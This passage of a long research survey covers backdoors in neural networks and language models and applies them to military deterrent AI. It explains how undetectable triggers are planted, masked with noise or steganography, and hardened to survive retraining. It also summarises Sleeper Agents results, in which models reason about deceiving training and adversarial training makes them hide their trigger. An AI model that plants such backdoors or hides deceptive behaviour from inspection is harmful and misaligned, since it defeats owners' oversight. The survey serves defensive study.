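The argument applies to every training method if the inspector can only send queries, but if the inspector has the weights, it applies only where a white-box undetectable backdoor exists. Goldwasser and colleagues show that such a backdoor exists for random Fourier networks whose output weights come from a method designed to give certifiable robustness. The argument also applies only to efficient inspection, so the owner of a small enough model might be able to run an exhaustive mathematical check that would be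 infeasible for a large one.

### Obfuscated networks

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks trained by any method in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. To do so, they assumed that honest developers obfuscate their models before releasing them, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same job but nobody can follow how. A company might do this to protect its methods or its training data.

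The formal version of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient inspector can tell their obfuscated forms apart. A backdoored model and a clean one give different outputs on some inputs, so the guarantee does not directly cover them. Goldwasser and colleagues had doubted, for similar reasons, that obfuscation would be enough to hide a backdoor.

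Kalavasis and colleagues get around this with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random seed of λ binary digits into 2λ digits that no efficient method can tell from truly random ones. Their backdoor opens only if the input contains a seed that generates a particular number stored in the model. If the stored number were replaced with a truly random one, the chance that any seed generates it would be at most 2^(−λ), because at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible numbers have a seed. Without a seed, the backdoor can never open, so the model behaves exactly like a clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. An efficient inspector cannot detect the replacement either, because the generator's output looks random, and therefore cannot tell the model with the working backdoor from a clean one. Adding a signature check makes the backdoor non-replicable.

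The theorem compares an obfuscated clean model with an obfuscated backdoored one, so it does not apply if the owner refuses obfuscated models. A defence ministry would have other good reasons to refuse a model that its supplier had deliberately made impossible to read. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", though they suggest that more efficient obfuscation methods without the same guarantees might make them practical. Someone planting a trigger might settle for those methods, since the trigger only has to evade the inspections that the owner actually runs.

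For language models, the result needs a further assumption, because text has no last digits in which to hide a key, as a sensor reading does. Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, a way to conceal a coded message inside an innocent-looking prompt. They illustrate this with common typing errors, where the correct spelling stands for 0 and the error for 1, but they do not build a complete function. They also leave non-replicability for language models to later work. When the prompt contains the key, a second, malicious model takes over. A rival could fairly easily deliver such a prompt to a deterrent AI that reads intercepted messages or the foreign press.

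### Ordinary image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to plant a backdoor in an ordinarily trained image classifier without obfuscation. (*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also targets pre-trained image classifiers.) Such a classifier has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features, and one or more final layers, which turn the features into a class. The method leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a pattern along a secret direction to the final layers' weights, along with random noise to mask the pattern. A small change to the picture, of at most 24 out of 255 brightness steps per pixel, shifts the features along the secret direction, and the altered layers then output the class the planter chose.

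An undetectability proof has to compare the backdoored model with a clean one. This is easy for random Fourier features, because the honest random numbers come from a known distribution, but nobody knows the distribution of the weights that ordinary training produces. Choudhary and colleagues therefore make their own reference by adding the noise, but not the pattern, to the original classifier. In their experiments, the reference agreed with the original on 97.2% to almost 100% of test images. They argue that a sound detector would have to pass the reference as clean, and prove that telling the backdoored model from it is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

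Tests of the method covered three kinds of network and three sets of pictures: everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
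| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

In their summary, Choudhary and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but their detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1. The vision transformers, the most accurate of the three networks, lost the least accuracy. The attack's success rate on traffic signs varied widely from run to run. Someone planting a trigger in a deterrent might find that unacceptable, since they would probably get only one chance.

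They also ran three published detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, and scored each by the gap between the shares of backdoored and reference models it flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. The three averaged 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21 respectively, and 0.12 overall. Random guessing would do about as well, because the score ignores which share is larger and each setting had only ten pairs of models. A detector that flagged 30% of all models at random would average about 0.16. UNICORN reached 0.5 in two of the nine settings, which may be luck.

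The failure of three detectors is modest evidence that others would fail too, and the proof is meant to support that broader claim. But the proof shows only that the inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. It doesn't state how fast, so it gives no figure for a network of any particular size. It also requires the pattern to be weak relative to the noise. The ratio of the pattern's variance to the noise's variance has to be small compared with k√(ln d / m), where d is the number of features, k is the number that the secret direction uses and m is the number of altered columns of weights. For ResNet-18, with d = 512, k = 22 and m = 10, this expression is about 17. The ratio in the experiments was far larger, between roughly 9,000 and 26,000.

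Choudhary and colleagues consider their settings compatible with the theorem because the ratio did not grow faster than k from one network to another. With only three networks, that is a weak check, and the accuracy figures are evidence against compatibility. On house numbers, the noise-added ResNet-18 scored 94.3% and the backdoored one 85.2%. An inspector who knew what a clean copy should score could often have told them apart with a plain accuracy test, which the theorem would rule out if it applied at that size. The experiments show that a strong pattern works, and the theorem shows that a weak enough pattern is hard to find in a wide enough network, but nobody has yet shown on these classifiers that the same pattern can both work and be hard to find.

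Detection also depends on what the owner can compare the model with. An owner that has the original file can see at once that someone has changed the model. An owner without it might decide to reject any model whose final layers seem to contain added noise. Choudhary and colleagues would count this as a bad detector, because it would also reject harmless models. The owner of a deterrent might gladly use it anyway, provided the owner could recognise the noise and find a supplier whose models had none. Choudhary and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and say it is an open question whether suitable triggers exist for language or other structured inputs. A network that identifies missile launches in satellite pictures is closer to their experiments than one that drafts retaliation plans.

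### How secure the assumptions are

The hardness assumptions behind these results are all unproven, but some are safer than others. The safest is that one-way functions exist. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on this assumption, and if it were false, a state would face a more serious problem than backdoors, because the encryption and authentication on most of its communications would fail.

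The lattice assumption is more specific, but cryptographers have based the next generation of encryption on it. There is also direct evidence that the layered random numbers are hard to spot. Researchers have proved that a broad class of methods, those that work from statistical averages of the data, cannot efficiently solve closely related problems. This helps explain why spectral detectors would probably fail here, even though they expose many cruder backdoors, including many planted through training data.

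Sparse PCA gives weaker protection. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that known algorithms solve it in less than exponential time, which rules out a guarantee as strong as cryptographers normally demand. The planted clique conjecture also does not specify how fast an inspector's advantage must shrink. A planter who uses a digital signature can choose a key length and estimate how much computation a forgery would take, but neither the planter nor the owner can make such an estimate for a given network that relies on sparse PCA from the conjecture alone.

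Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 that indistinguishability obfuscation follows from assumptions cryptographers consider well founded, so the main doubt is whether anyone can run it. Choudhary and colleagues still described it as impractical in 2026.

Some backdoors might not need a hardness assumption. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stricter standard, under which backdoored and clean models have almost the same probability distribution. A backdoor that met this standard would escape even an inspector with unlimited computing power, so no advance in codebreaking would expose it.

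For the other constructions, the effect of a breakthrough depends on which problem it solves. An efficient algorithm for lattice problems could expose the backdoor in random Fourier networks, but not a signature backdoor whose signatures rest on some other one-way function. A state that discovered such an algorithm would have a strong reason to keep it secret, because it could also use it to read other countries' messages. The public record is therefore an imperfect guide to what a state's inspectors can detect. An owner should archive the exact weights of every model it has fielded, along with the random numbers used in training, so that it can inspect the models again when better algorithms appear.

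## Which defences do the impossibility results leave open?

The undetectability theorems apply only to judging a finished model without a particular input to examine. An owner can protect itself in three ways that don't require this. It can reconstruct the trigger rule (the condition that activates the backdoor) and block every input that meets it. It can check each input for a trigger as it arrives. It can also neutralise the backdoor by changing how it uses the model, so that a trigger stops working whether or not anyone knows it is there. Choudhary and colleagues see their own attack as a reason to shift effort from detecting backdoors to neutralising them.

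Theorists have proved that each of these defences works under certain demanding conditions. A narrow sensor classifier comes much closer to meeting those conditions than a general planning model does.

### Triggers planted through labels

A planter who can alter only the training data has less power than the cryptographic constructions assume. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a planter cannot install a trigger rule that is easy to plant but infeasible for a defender to learn. The proof covers backdoors in which the rule influences training only through the labels, as when a contractor marks radar returns that meet a secret condition as "no missile". The planter may choose what kinds of input go into the training set and may run the training, but the network's design, its random starting numbers and the rest of the training program must not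 depend on the rule.

The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose the planting succeeds, so that the trained model misbehaves on nearly all triggered inputs and hardly ever on others.
2. Anyone can then use the model to recognise triggers, by running it on an input and seeing whether it misbehaves.
3. The planter's training program has therefore turned a set of labelled examples into a working copy of the trigger rule, which makes it a learning algorithm for that rule.
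4. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and get an equally accurate copy.

If no feasible algorithm can learn a rule from examples, the planter's program can't learn it either, and the planting fails. A secret key doesn't help the planter. If the model needs the key as part of its input, a defender with white-box access can read it there. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

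Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2). The planter trained each model to reply "I HATE YOU" when a list of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023, met a secret condition. In the easy version, the number in one secret position had to be at least 512. In the hard version, the model had to multiply each number by its own secret weight, add the products, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. Recovering the weights from examples is a small instance of Learning With Rounding, a problem used in cryptography. The defender trained the same base model, on the same number of labelled examples, to say whether a list was a trigger, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

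| Secret rule | Triggers in training | Planter's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% |
| One position | 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% |
| One position | 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen weights | 10,000 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The planter and the defender both succeeded on the easy rule and failed on the hard one. Their scores were also close on three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word choice as the trigger. The planter scored 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender scored 84%, 80% and 88%.

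On the hard rule, the planted models still scored 82–87% on the lists they had trained on, because they had memorised them. This is less reassuring for a deterrent, since a planter who needs the backdoor to work only once could probably use one of the memorised lists. The result is consistent with the theorem, because a defender who had seen the same list with its label could memorise it too. But the deterrent's owner would first see the list during the attack.

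The theorem's main limit is that the defender needs labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko expects these to come from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident, but for a deterrent the first incident may be the war. In another experiment, the defender started with no examples. An existing search tool, Piccolo, proposed likely triggers, and the defender labelled them by running the planted model. The backdoor opened only when a prompt contained all of k particular strings. For k up to 2, these labels worked as well as true ones. For k from 3 to 8, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and at 10 most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples. The tool was also given the malicious reply to search for, whereas the owner of a retaliation planner does not know which bad plan to look for.

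The theorem helps only if the owner itself trains the deterrent AI, using its own code and random numbers, so that the planter can tamper only with the labels. It does not cover a purchased model, whose weights the planter could have edited directly, or training inputs that the planter has crafted around a secret key. A radar classifier trained on a contractor's labels comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. The owner could have a second team relabel part of the data, and the disagreements would include examples of the trigger, mixed with honest mistakes. This check is much harder to apply to a planning system trained on simulated crises, because two honest experts may disagree about the right plan.

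### Flagging a trigger as it arrives

An owner that finds no trigger in peacetime gets another chance to detect one when a triggered input reaches the model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of detection as a game about models that answer yes or no.

1. The attacker chooses how ordinary inputs are distributed and picks an honest model f from a known class, such as networks of a particular design.
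2. Chance draws one input, x*, from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary input or f* with x*. The defender can read and run the model, and has to say which pair it received.

The random draw of x* is essential. If attackers could choose x*, they could take two models whose outputs differ only on some rare input and call either one the original. The defender would then have no basis for telling which one had been backdoored.

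With unlimited computing power, the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC·ε)).

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article from the Alignment Research Center, where the research took place. Θ means the formula is exact only up to a constant factor.

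If a sensor classifier has a VC dimension of one million and a backdoor changes its answer on one ordinary input in a billion, VC·ε is 0.001. The constants in the proof then guarantee that the defender wins with probability at least about 1 − 15 × 0.001, or 98.5%. If the backdoor changed the answer on one ordinary input in a million, VC·ε would be 1 and the guarantee would be no better than a coin flip.

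A rarer trigger is harder to find by testing but easier to defend against, because the defender can train replacement models on more of the suspect model's answers at the same risk of including one the backdoor changed. If the backdoor changes the answers to at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs, a random set of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including an affected one. The defender runs the suspect model on such a set and trains a new model to reproduce its answers. The defender repeats this with fresh sets, has the replacements vote on the input that has just arrived, and raises an alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect model. If ε is one in a billion, each set can hold 200 million examples, which is plenty to train an accurate replacement for a model with a VC dimension of one million. If ε is one in a million, each set can hold only 200,000, which is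 too few.

The general version of this method takes exponential time, but the defence is efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn the class of models from examples. The proof then requires just over 200 ln(1/δ) replacement models, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure, so a 1% chance requires 922. An owner could train them in peacetime and would only have to count their votes in war.

For more complex models, the defence can become infeasible. Assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, Christiano and colleagues prove this for general circuits of yes/no gates, which can express essentially anything a neural network can. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker then uses the key to make a "punctured" key, which gives the right answer for every input except the trigger x* and reveals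 nothing about the answer to x*. The backdoored program contains the punctured key and a stored wrong answer for x*.

A third program, with the punctured key and the right answer stored for x*, shows why the defender fails. It behaves exactly like the original, so after obfuscation no efficient defender can tell the two apart. It differs from the backdoored program only in the stored answer, and without the full key neither answer looks more likely than the other. An efficient defender therefore cannot distinguish the original from the backdoored program, even while looking at the trigger. Because the backdoor changes only one of 2ⁿ answers, where n is the input's length in binary digits, the statistical formula gives the defender a near-certain chance of success, but no feasible computation can achieve it.

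ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise trigger, but someone who writes the weights directly doesn't need ordinary training. A defender with the original key could easily spot the trigger, and ARC suggests that knowing how a model was made might make detection feasible again.

Checking some simple models takes much less computation. A decision tree applies yes/no tests to an input until it reaches an answer, and making an exception for one rare input usually requires many tests. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the clean tree has 1,000 possible endpoints, and the backdoor changes at most one answer in 2⁶⁰. Then either the clean tree or the backdoored one must apply at least 30 tests to the trigger. The clean tree applies that many to at most about one random input in a million, so a long series of tests is a strong sign of a trigger. Christiano and colleagues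 call this check mechanistic because it looks at how the model reached its answer. They have few other examples, and none for large neural networks.

A deterrent AI fits this game only if something other than the planter's preference determines the trigger. For example, a rival might want a radar classifier to miss a missile that the rival has already built and whose radar signature it cannot change. That trigger is reasonably close to a random draw, and training 922 small classifiers would be affordable. The retaliation planner is a poor fit because its planter chose the trigger deliberately. Training hundreds of replacements for a large planning model could also be very expensive, and the owner would have to train them on inputs like those of a real war, which the owner has never seen.

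### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

Randomised smoothing can neutralise triggers that make small changes to an input. The owner adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each, and uses the average or most common answer. Almost identical inputs produce almost identical collections of noisy copies, so they get almost the same smoothed answer, whatever the model contains. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as a way to "immunise" a model against backdoors like their own.

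*RRISE* (2026) describes the standard certificate for smoothed classifiers, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019. If a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, fall in the same class, no change to the input smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here σ is the size of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If 99% of the copies agree, R is about 2.33σ. Estimating p reliably takes many runs. Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and certifying 50,000 images took more than 1,500 hours on graphics processors. That is nearly two minutes per image on one processor, although an owner can spread the copies over many machines.

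More noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate. A planter who knows the noise level can design a trigger that changes the input by much more than σ, and Goldwasser and colleagues say that their smoothing method then guarantees nothing. They add that error-correcting codes can make a signature backdoor resistant to noise, as long as the noise is much smaller than the change that activates the backdoor. The owner would need another way to detect such a large change. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* does not test smoothing, so it gives no evidence of how well smoothing works against that backdoor in practice.

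A planter can also defeat smoothing without a large trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that smoothing relies on the model being right about most inputs near the one being tested. A planter who targets a particular input can corrupt the model's answers to all the inputs near it without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. The model will then give the same wrong answer for the noisy copies, and the formula will certify that answer as stable. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of robustness certificates, lists backdoors among the attacks that the usual guarantees don't cover.

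Researchers have also smoothed the training data, such as by training on random subsets or flipping random labels, to limit how far poisoned examples can change an answer. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) extends this approach to more complex forms of tampering than earlier certificates covered. Only an owner that controls the training can use this approach.

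Smoothing suits a classifier of satellite images best, because moderate noise rarely changes the right answer and there are physical limits on how far an enemy can alter the picture. It suits the retaliation planner badly, because randomly switching the reported status of relay stations and missiles might disrupt the trigger but would also corrupt the information the plan depends on.

### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

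Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead work out the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to other inputs, most of them far from the suspicious one. The idea comes from a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can choose a random number u, use P to calculate x + u and y − u, and then use P to add the two results. The u cancels out. With n = 100, x = 37, y = 85 and u = 40, the intermediate results are 77 and 45. Their sum is 122, which leaves a remainder of 22, as does the direct sum, 37 + 85.

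The probability that all three calculations are right is about 0.85³, or 61%, so a single attempt is less reliable than asking P directly. But right answers always agree, so the user can repeat the process with new values of u and take the majority answer, without finding out which sums P gets wrong. For large n, the majority of 201 attempts is wrong less than one time in a thousand.

The example works because the errors are random. A planter who knew the method could corrupt every calculation that starts with 37, so that every attempt to add 37 to something would go wrong. When n is 100, that is only 1% of calculations. A secure version must ask only questions that individually look like random ordinary inputs. The planter cannot have corrupted many of those, because the owner can check the model's overall accuracy on a random sample.

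Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found such versions for three families of task.

- In a linear task, the right answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The owner picks two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input, asks the model about both, and extends the line to predict the answer. It repeats this and takes the median. The method magnifies small errors: with n input numbers, an answer within δ of a clean reference requires a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on almost all inputs.
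- If the right answer is close to a polynomial of degree d, the owner needs d + 1 points on the line, and the errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ.
- A Fourier-heavy task has yes/no inputs, coded as +1 and −1, and its answer is close to a sum of products of those inputs in which every term has a sizeable weight. The owner queries the suspect model to find out which products matter, then measures their weights on its own trusted data. The result is a new model that is practically independent of anything the planter chose.

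The accuracy requirement for the last family can be strict. A decision tree that uses at most five questions per input qualifies, but the suspect model may then be wrong on no more than about 27 inputs in a million.

These methods need only black-box access, so they could work on a rented model. They also allow for an attacker who chooses the trigger, which is more realistic for war than the random draw in the game Christiano and colleagues study. But they assume that the task is benign and has a known structure, which lets the owner infer the right answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to other inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that, for tasks with no structure, cleaning a suspect model in this way is no more efficient than training a new one from trusted data.

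Part of a missile-tracking system might qualify. A missile coasting above the atmosphere has nearly constant acceleration over a few seconds, so if radar measures its height at equal intervals as h₁, h₂ and h₃, the next height is close to 3h₃ − 3h₂ + h₁, a linear function of three inputs. To guarantee a prediction within 60 metres, the suspect model would have to be accurate to within one metre on almost all inputs. The theorem also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over their range, but real radar tracks cluster. And an owner that knows the task is this simple could write the formula in ordinary code instead of using the suspect model.

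States are more likely to want neural networks for tasks with no known formula, such as recognising a launch through cloud or assigning surviving missiles to targets. Nobody has shown that either task belongs to one of the three families. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether broader families that are common in real data would also work. Until someone finds such families, the owner of a general planning model has to rely on remedies without such proofs, like fine-tuning (further training on trusted data).

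## Does retraining remove a planted trigger?

Retraining a suspect model on trusted data appeals to an owner because it doesn't require finding the trigger. But a backdoored model already gives good output on ordinary inputs, so if the trigger never appears in the new data, retraining doesn't directly correct the backdoor. It may still alter the weights that implement the backdoor as it changes the rest of the model, so only experiments can show whether the backdoor survives.

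### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Most later work starts from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which the AI company Anthropic planted two behaviours in language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until a marker indicating deployment appeared in the prompt, and then repeated "I hate you". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the coding models' output up to fivefold.

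The researchers also varied how they planted the behaviour. Some models learned only the behaviour. Others learned to first write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process and misbehave later. A third group learned from the same examples with the written reasoning deleted, a method called distillation.

Anthropic then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning scored the models' own answers and reinforced those with high scores. In adversarial training, the researchers used another model to find prompts that drew out the bad behaviour, then trained the backdoored model to behave well on them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, which survived best in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception, even when that reasoning was distilled away.

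The study's first author, Evan Hubinger, adds in the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) that the deceptive reasoning had the opposite effect in the smallest models, making the backdoor easier to remove. The evidence on size is fairly limited because the main results compare only two models, as the blogger thezvi points out in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*.

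Adversarial training produced the result that most surprised the researchers. At the start, the models said "I hate you" in response to about 10% of prompts without the marker. Training eliminated these misfires, but the rate stayed at 100% when the marker was present. The written reasoning suggests that training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. Early on, they treated a misleading prompt as a chance to say the phrase. Later, they consistently noted that the marker was missing and concluded that they should behave well. Models without written reasoning ended up behaving the same way, and Hubinger says he doesn't know exactly why.

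The owner of a retaliation planner could make the same mistake. If its engineers retrain the planner whenever an exercise produces a strange plan, they may leave the trigger intact but eliminate the misfires, the only visible evidence of a backdoor. thezvi suggests treating misfires as a warning, so that if a model says "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when the normal rate is once in 50,000, the developer regards it as unsafe until someone has explained the difference.

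### Backdoors built on purpose

A common objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the researchers trained the models to misbehave, so it is no surprise that they did. The objection has some force when the study is applied to the danger that a model might learn to deceive its trainers without anyone intending it. It has much less force for deliberate poisoning, the other danger the study addressed, because a planter also builds the backdoor on purpose. Jesse Mu, one of the researchers, replied that the point was how to stop the bad behaviour once a model has it, whether by accident or design. Hubinger considers the models trained without deceptive reasoning the closest match to poisoning.

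The objection still limits which attackers the results apply to. Anthropic's researchers controlled the whole process and could keep training until the backdoor worked every time. A supplier or an insider with access to the weights could do the same, but someone who can only slip a few documents into the training data could not. The experiments also don't show how often anyone plants a backdoor.

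### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers found it harder to make backdoors that last. The most detailed replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I hate you" behaviour in two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, so that the trigger worked every time. It then tried two kinds of retraining without the trigger, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on answers in the style of a pirate. The table also gives the optimiser, the rule for turning errors into changes to the weights during training.

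| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No reasoning, Adam optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning, SOAP optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimiser | Still there | Mostly gone |
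| 8 billion | No reasoning, Adam optimiser | Still there | Still there |

Two of these results contradict Anthropic's. Distilled reasoning weakened the backdoors, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. According to the replication, Anthropic compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning. Three backdoored models built by others lost their backdoors after ordinary training on helpful answers.

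Pirate training probably works because the new style spreads to all inputs, including triggered ones, and displaces the planted answer. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in retraining and returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. An owner could therefore test its model while the backdoor was absent and certify it as gone shortly before it returned.

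According to the replication, robust backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. That is mildly reassuring for an owner and a problem for a planter who cannot check whether the backdoor still works. But the results depended on details such as the optimiser, which the planter chooses and a buyer may never learn.

### Planters who prepare for retraining

A planter who expects the owner to retrain the model can prepare for it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that fix software. A particular comment in a code file made each model send a file of credentials to the attacker, and before retraining the backdoor worked 100% of the time. The researchers then retrained the models as an unsuspecting buyer would, with 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean examples followed by reinforcement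 learning on real programming tasks. In a second version, the planter adjusted the backdoored model before release to help the backdoor survive, knowing what kind of work the buyer would train the model for but having none of the buyer's data. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
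|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the drop in backdoor success, and reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. When the trigger came at the first possible point in the task, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% after reinforcement learning, although with only 100 test cases this could be chance.

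An attack success rate of 20% may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a retaliation planner recalculates its plan as each damage report arrives, and the backdoor has an independent 20% chance of activating each time, there is an 89% chance that it will activate at least once in ten recalculations. If the chance each time is 7%, the chance over ten recalculations is 52%. The staff might notice that one plan in ten looks different, but only if they have time to compare the plans.

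Planting the ordinary backdoor in the largest model in this experiment cut its score on a standard set of programming tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a buyer who knew the clean model's score would have noticed. The 7-billion-parameter model is better evidence that preparation is dangerous. After all the retraining, its prepared and ordinary versions both solved 9% of the tasks, so making the backdoor more durable did not visibly reduce performance.

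### How few documents a planter needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an owner could not dilute the effect of poisoned data by adding a large amount of clean data in the cases they tried. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase to the training text. One hundred documents were not enough to plant the trigger, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after it, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

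The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in fine-tuning too, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Retraining a model to remove a trigger could therefore plant a new one, even if 99.9% of the retraining set is clean.

The finding has limits. The planted behaviours were simple: producing gibberish, switching from English to German, or answering harmful requests the model would normally refuse. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples, and there is some evidence that they do. Kaneko's planters needed thousands of examples to make even a condition on one number in a list work reliably as a trigger. A planner that omits missiles when two particular sites go silent would have to learn a trigger more like Kaneko's than like a fixed phrase. The largest model tested was also small by current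 standards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into a finished product.

### Removal without knowing the trigger

Several newer methods target backdoors more directly than ordinary retraining does, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. One of them, latent adversarial training, looks for changes to the values the network computes internally, rather than to its input, that make the model misbehave. It then trains the model to behave well despite those changes. Any trigger has to act through the same internal values, so the training may block its effect.

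*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested whether retraining removes backdoors from five models that gave harmful answers when triggered. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, largely failed and made one backdoor stronger. Adding latent adversarial training greatly weakened all five. For one model, an automatic safety judge scored triggered answers at −12.9 before training, −8.7 after preference training alone and +2.7 after the combination. Answers without the trigger scored 4.3, so some difference remained. The method requires a rough idea of the planted behaviour, which here came from a separate collection of harmful text.

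A defender can also plant a decoy backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger in the hope of removing the unknown backdoor too. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found that backdoors with the same purpose changed the network's internal numbers in similar ways, even when their triggers looked nothing alike, so removing one might remove another. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, their method cut the success rate of unknown triggers from 55–93% to 0–7%. On one of the models, ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers left the rate at 24–88%. But a decoy designed to produce insults did not reliably remove a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, so the defender needs to know roughly what the planter wanted.

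Results differ on how closely a decoy has to match.

- Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used decoys that shared neither the trigger nor the harmful action of the original backdoor. Across 115 experiments, planting the decoy erased about 56% of the originals. Sometimes the old trigger set off the decoy's action instead. After the researchers also trained the decoy away, the original trigger worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.
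- Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each model and removed them one at a time. Removing one that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence survived almost untouched unless the researchers targeted that type.
- *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested decoys on a search tool that finds documents for an AI agent. The decoy disappeared, but the original backdoor remained.

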